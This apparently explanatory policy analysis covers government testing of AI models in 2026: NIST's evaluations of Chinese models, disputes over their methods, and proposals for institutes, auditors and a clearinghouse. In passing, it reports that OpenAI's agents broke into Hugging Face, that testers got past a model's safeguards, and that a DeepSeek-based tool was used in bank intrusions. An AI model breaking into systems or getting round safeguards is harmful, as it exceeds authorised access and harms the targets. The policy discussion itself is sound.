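In NIST's release on the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The AI Action Plan had instructed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST still lists American dominance of international standards among its aims. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the center "likely has its own political agenda".

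Critics also questioned the methods. Decrypt objected in May 2026 that nobody outside the center could reproduce the results on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because two of the nine benchmarks were private and these showed the largest gaps. Two benchmarks were private, but the largest gap, 39 points, was on the hacking puzzles, which the center describes as public. Keeping some questions private also makes sense, because a developer can train a model on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same trend on separate sets of public and private benchmarks, but the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

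The criticism of the cost comparison is stronger. The center excluded American models that were significantly weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini and removed the comparisons in which DeepSeek would have looked best. The UK institute compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 and found that DeepSeek solved the same tasks for $0.28 each, compared with $12.50 for Opus. The center's choice is reasonable for a buyer looking for the cheapest model of a given ability, but the UK comparison is more useful to a company that now pays for Opus.

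The Decoder also disputed the claim that China was falling further behind, because an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. Epoch's figures suggest a slight widening. Whether the gap appears to be growing depends partly on which subjects go into the average. The center gave its five areas equal weight, and DeepSeek was nearly level in one and far behind in others. A pseudonymous developer quoted by Decrypt denied that any gap existed. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated networks.

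The measurements themselves look sound. The center reported results that favored Chinese models, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The center and the UK institute independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

Political influence is more visible in what the center tests and publishes. The center measures how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, and its assigned tasks cover foreign influence only from adversaries' systems. These reports include American open models only for comparison.

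The joint report on Kimi K3 does not name the American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) says that "top, unnamed US models" averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the best named model in the GLM-5.2 report scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2's own score rose by about three points between the two reports, so the setup may have changed a little. Readers cannot tell which American models improved so much, or whether the public can use them.

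### Who used the findings, and what lawmakers still lack

Senator Ted Budd cited the center's work on DeepSeek in June 2026 when he asked the administration to let the center publish again. The Republican chairmen of two House committees have used the work most fully so far, in a report of November 20, 2026, that followed a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite NIST for the claim that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the most capable at hacking among open models released to date. If they mean GLM-5.2, the claim was out of date by July 23, when the two institutes found Kimi K3 to be stronger, but they may mean a later model. Their most alarming claim, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, relies on a test by an unnamed American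 developer. That developer may well be right, but it has a commercial interest in the result if it sells a competing closed model.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national program for American open models with shared evaluation facilities (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), the columnist Tom Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks, since it warns mainly of problems that ordinary tests might miss.

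Little in the companies' explanations suggests that the companies relied on government tests. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted. Cursor, a coding platform that built its own model on one of Moonshot's, said it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

Some members of Congress know more than the public because the committees received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex. But the published reports lack most of the evidence needed for a general rule. NIST's summary of the 2025 evaluation and the four later reports give no results on hidden backdoors, although looking for them is one of the center's tasks and they are among the main reasons for distrusting Chinese models in particular. Lawmakers also have no recent public tests of American open models in their own right, or of any open model with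 its refusals removed.

The House report gives the example of an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would not have stopped that attacker. To judge whether stricter rules for open weights would have helped, lawmakers would need to know whether gpt-oss, or a closed model with a public jailbreak, could have done the same job.

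## Arguments for keeping, shrinking, moving or replacing an institute

Lawmakers still lack some tests, such as a public test of an American open model with its refusals removed. These tests require skilled people, computers and permission to publish. Few people in the 2026 debate object to such testing, but there is disagreement about whether a larger institute, a smaller one, a security agency, an independent authority or private auditors should do it.

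### The case for a larger institute

Supporters argue that only a state can combine classified knowledge of weapons with early access to unreleased models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, supports the point about access, crediting the UK institute with more pre-release access than any other independent body has achieved. Since the paper came out in June, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed private evaluators in their companies. If they keep that promise, the case for a government tester will depend more on its classified knowledge and on funding that doesn't come from developers.

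Supporters also say that developers shouldn't grade their own models. Hatheway argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge. This is a good argument for outside testing, but the tester could be a private auditor instead of a government.

Testers are also hard to replace. According to Transformer, the US center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. A few resignations could remove much of that talent. Even the UK body, which had £100 million and companies willing to cooperate, took more than two years to reach about 90 technical staff.

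Members of both parties in Congress support a larger budget for the center. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the Republican chairman of the House science committee backed amendments to raise the center's funding and thought the right figure might be even higher. House members had made a similar request in April in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which puts NIST's spending on AI research and measurement at $55 million, of which the center gets less than a fifth.

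More money would not make anyone listen to the center, though. Transformer describes it as sidelined rather than threatened. The decision to block Anthropic's models in June resulted from a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, David Sacks and several business leaders. A tenfold budget would probably not have given the center a place among them. Supporters of a larger institute therefore also need a rule requiring an official to consider its findings.

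### What OpenAI would gain

On June 3, 2026, the day after Trump's order on voluntary reviews, OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would ask Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing. The company also wanted the department to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. But Altman would oppose any rule requiring developers to get government approval before a release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* calls the line between these two requests "the whole argument".

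By September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking Congress for more, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate could mean that a company has to complete a test before release, which fits what Altman said in June, or that it has to pass one, which is close to the approval he opposed.

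OpenAI would gain from a larger center. Government scientists with classified knowledge would look for dangerous flaws in its models at public expense, and the company could cite their work to customers. A well-funded center without legal powers would also weaken the argument for a licensing agency. If a model later caused harm, the company that submitted it could point out that the government had tested it too.

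The public would also benefit from the tests, so OpenAI's interest in them is a poor reason to refuse funding. But before Congress funds them, it should settle who decides whether the results are published. Taxpayers would be paying for a company's marketing if it could advertise a good result and keep a bad one private.

In its September policy statement, OpenAI also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Someone would have to measure whether a model had reached that point, and rival companies are unlikely to accept OpenAI's measurements.

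### The case for doing less

Critics usually object to part of an institute's work without asking a government to close the institute. One complaint is duplication. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

The US institute chose Scale AI, a company that sells testing, as an outside evaluator in February 2025. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company said that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive. Under the agreement, the institute and Scale would design tests together, Scale would run them, and each developer would choose whether to share its results with the institute. That choice is a serious weakness,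 because developers with bad results have the most reason to keep them private.

Private evaluators also have less independence than the duplication argument assumes. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, private evaluators need developers' money as well as their goodwill, which makes them a weak substitute for an institute that needs only the goodwill.

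A second complaint is mission creep. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the first institutes had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no "catch-all" responsibilities. The US center has since taken on duties such as opposing foreign regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper that rates several systems of AI governance, counts two changes to the UK institute's mandate in 15 months. These are good reasons to shorten an institute's list of duties but not to cut its budget, since a government could drop the extra duties and spend the money on testing.

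Critics also worry that institutes are too close to the companies. Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* puts the UK institute in the same "second party" group as OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. It ranks third parties, such as journalists and independent researchers, as the most independent, but treats all these groups as complementary. An institute can reduce the problem by publishing its methods and results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the UK institute's accountability as adequate partly because the institute publishes evaluation reports and lets anyone use its test software, Inspect.

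The most damaging complaint is that nobody has shown how much the tests achieve. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that results predict much about behavior outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex. Governments can also ignore results, as the American government apparently did in June. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though the American and British testers had got past its safeguards.

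Supporters can reply that testing mostly leads developers to change their models, not their release dates. Developers credit the UK institute with finding flaws that the companies then fix. But published records don't show how many of these flaws the companies would have found on their own. Institutes could provide better evidence if, after a flaw is fixed, they published what they had reported and what the developer changed.

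Poor testing methods are also a reason to fund research into better ones. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake that the agent made while booking it. Every developer would benefit from a better test, so no single developer has much reason to pay for one that its rivals can use.

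Finally, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has raised the fear that the federal reviews could turn into licensing by stages. Events since the summer make this more plausible. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But these demands followed real incidents and would continue if the center closed, and a future licensing body would then have worse measurements on which to base its decisions.

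### Moving the testers to a security agency or the White House

The government already moved part of the work in June, when it put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of classified tests. Security agencies are good at keeping secrets, but the Brennan Center doubts in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that all three have the expertise. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, can't lead on AI risks across the government.

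The NSA specializes in intelligence and cybersecurity, while institutes also test for biological risks and loss of control. A tester inside an intelligence agency would probably publish even less than the US center does now.

Some people expect that moving the testers closer to the White House would bring them more influence and money. The UK institute, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, gives this view some support. But companies and political allies also have access to a president, and testers in the White House would work among people who can make bargains with those groups. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks had already left his job as AI adviser when he helped delay the June order, and he dropped his opposition after the administration shortened the review period.

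| Host | Secrecy | Expertise | Exposure to political direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Works with classified partners; has a tradition of publishing | Measurement and model testing | The Commerce Secretary can rewrite the mandate |
| Security agency | Strong, with little publication | Mainly cyber | Depends on leaders whom the president can replace |
| White House | Officials decide case by case | Few testers of its own | Highest |
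| Independent agency | Congress can set the rules | Would have to hire | Lower on paper, but less so after recent court rulings |
| Contract laboratory | Depends on its contract | Could pay closer to industry rates | Indirect, through the department that funds it |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes the contract laboratory in the last row. The laboratory would be a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department. Such centers work for the government but can recruit more freely than an ordinary agency. This would help with pay, the problem that slowed hiring at the EU's AI Office. It would do less for freedom to publish, because the department would still control the contract.

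The Brennan Center wants Congress to create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them, since only Congress can establish and fund one. Congress has traditionally protected such agencies by giving their leaders fixed terms and limiting the president's power to fire them, but that protection is now weaker. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh say they believe two Supreme Court cases will erode agencies' independence and expertise. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

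Moving the institute to any of these hosts would also leave open who decides if the testers and the developer in a federal review still disagree after 30 days, a question the Brennan Center raises.

### Private auditors and the California bills

Fathom, which campaigns for private verification, describes its model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under this model, the government sets standards for safe outcomes, licensed organizations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in get a trusted label and more legal certainty. The Fortune article adds that independent checks could help insurers, who now have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic AI risks.

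A system of private auditors would still need public testers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a version in which the US center would work with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can measure an AI model against a limit, but someone without a commercial interest has to set the limit and check the auditor's methods. Private auditors would therefore mainly replace an institute's routine work.

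Competition between auditors can also lower standards. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently managed pooled fund. To qualify, assessors would need a record of red teaming and strong internal security. They would use approved methods that the fund could update.

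California's legislature took up two of these problems in 2026. One bill would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI supported both in September, along with bills on companion chatbots and biological screening, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California already requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, so outside assessors would have a written commitment to start from.

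A state can act without waiting for Congress, and the largest developers would find it hard to avoid California. But California has no classified weapons program, so its assessors would need federal help with the most sensitive tests. Congress could also override state rules, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Under that version, strict auditor rules in California could survive.

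### The evaluation clearinghouse

Garcia and Siegel Singh published their proposal on September 28, 2026, the day before the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own outside evaluator. Their clearinghouse would take that choice away from the companies that join. It would work roughly like this:

1. The federal government creates the clearinghouse and gives it direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
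2. The clearinghouse sets minimum benchmarks and standards, and accredits the firms that meet them.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new firms enter the market.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor.

The paper compares this with crash tests, drug approval and financial audits. Its fourth step goes further than American accounting rules, under which an independent board oversees the auditors of public companies but each company still hires its own. If the clearinghouse assigns the work, an auditor doesn't lose the next contract by writing a harsh report.

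The funding is the weak point, because the fee is voluntary. Suppose six developers each pay a sixth of the cost and two leave after critical audits. The clearinghouse would lose a third of its income or have to charge the other four 50 percent more, which would give them a reason to leave too. The developers with the most to hide might never join. Congress could make the fee compulsory, or let only participating companies sell to the government, but either change would make the proposal much harder to pass.

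Garcia and Siegel Singh propose private auditors partly because they expect more partisan influence on federal agencies. But a federal body would accredit the auditors and assign their work, so an administration could still favor friendly firms. The expertise would at least be spread over several organizations that could keep working for other clients if the clearinghouse failed, whereas a government institute that loses its staff has no such reserve.

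The clearinghouse would work best next to an institute because, like the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, it would need people who can judge auditors' methods.

### What studies of agency survival measured

Political scientists have studied why some government bodies last and others don't, mostly by looking at bodies larger and older than any AI institute. They disagree about what counts as an ending. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if its former staff do the same work under a new legal entity. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2018) would drop the language of life and death and study "transitions". This approach suits AI institutes that governments have so far renamed and moved but not closed.

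Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. In that period, 251 of them ended, or 59 percent (Lewis gives 62 percent, apparently by mistake). He modelled the hazard rate, an agency's chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. A factor with coefficient *b* multiplies this rate by *e*ᵇ. The rate was about half as high for agencies created by statute (*b* = −0.73). It was about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the founding president (*b* = 0.52), and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress (*b* = 0.67).

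These numbers give a rough idea of the US center's situation. It began under a Democratic president and a Republican House. Since January 2025 it has faced a president from the other party and one-party control of government, which together multiply the rate by *e*¹·¹⁹, or about 3.3. One-party control ends when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but the House majority will then differ from the one in 2023, which adds a small and less certain risk (*b* = 0.26). The multiplier falls to about 2.2. A statute would lower it to about 1 if a law passed after a body is set up protects it as well as a law that creates it, which Lewis did not test. The calculation leaves out his control variables, such as war and unemployment.

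It is only an illustration, because Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual. He also didn't count renaming an agency or transferring it whole as ending it. By his definition, the US center has survived every change since 2023, including the halt to its published evaluations. A statute doesn't prevent that kind of damage. In 2025, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team put on leave almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, a community service agency with a basis in law, as Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure* recounts.

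Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Closeness to the president protected a body at first but became a liability after about 4.4 years. Independence was a liability at first and became an advantage after about 5.5 years. The US center, founded in November 2023, will reach 4.4 years in spring 2028. The exact date means little for an AI institute, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that a move to the White House would bring lasting benefits.

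Unlike Lewis, Boin and colleagues found that bodies created by law were not significantly more likely to survive, after accounting for other factors. An expiry date had no significant effect either, so the five-year limit in the pending House bill for the center may matter less than it seems. Democrats had created the New Deal bodies, but they also ended 83 percent of those that disappeared. Boin and colleagues concluded that founders should design bodies that can adapt, since no combination of features guarantees survival.

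*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examined British executive agencies, which run services for ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their targets were no less likely to be closed than others, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. This suggests that good work may not protect the UK institute. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to be closed, which is an argument for funding the institute through fees, but charging developers would make it depend on them.

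Three years of survival is weak evidence that an institute is safe from closure. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close agencies only after learning about them, so the risk can rise before it falls. Most ministers have had little time to learn what an AI institute does. Carpenter and Lewis also predict fewer closures when deficits are high, because closing an agency costs money. That effect should be weaker for institutes with small staffs and budgets.

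Some research covers AI institutes themselves, but it mostly describes their design. Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes with four similar bodies in October 2024, when the oldest had been an institute for less than a year, so they could not have measured how long institutes survive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judged in April 2026 that the international network was coming to exist in name only because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. But three months later, the American and British institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3.

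*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is an index that compares countries by whether they have a national research institution, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risk and at least one official safety report since 2024. The United States met the last condition with the joint tests of 2024 and will still meet it however long the halt to new evaluations lasts.
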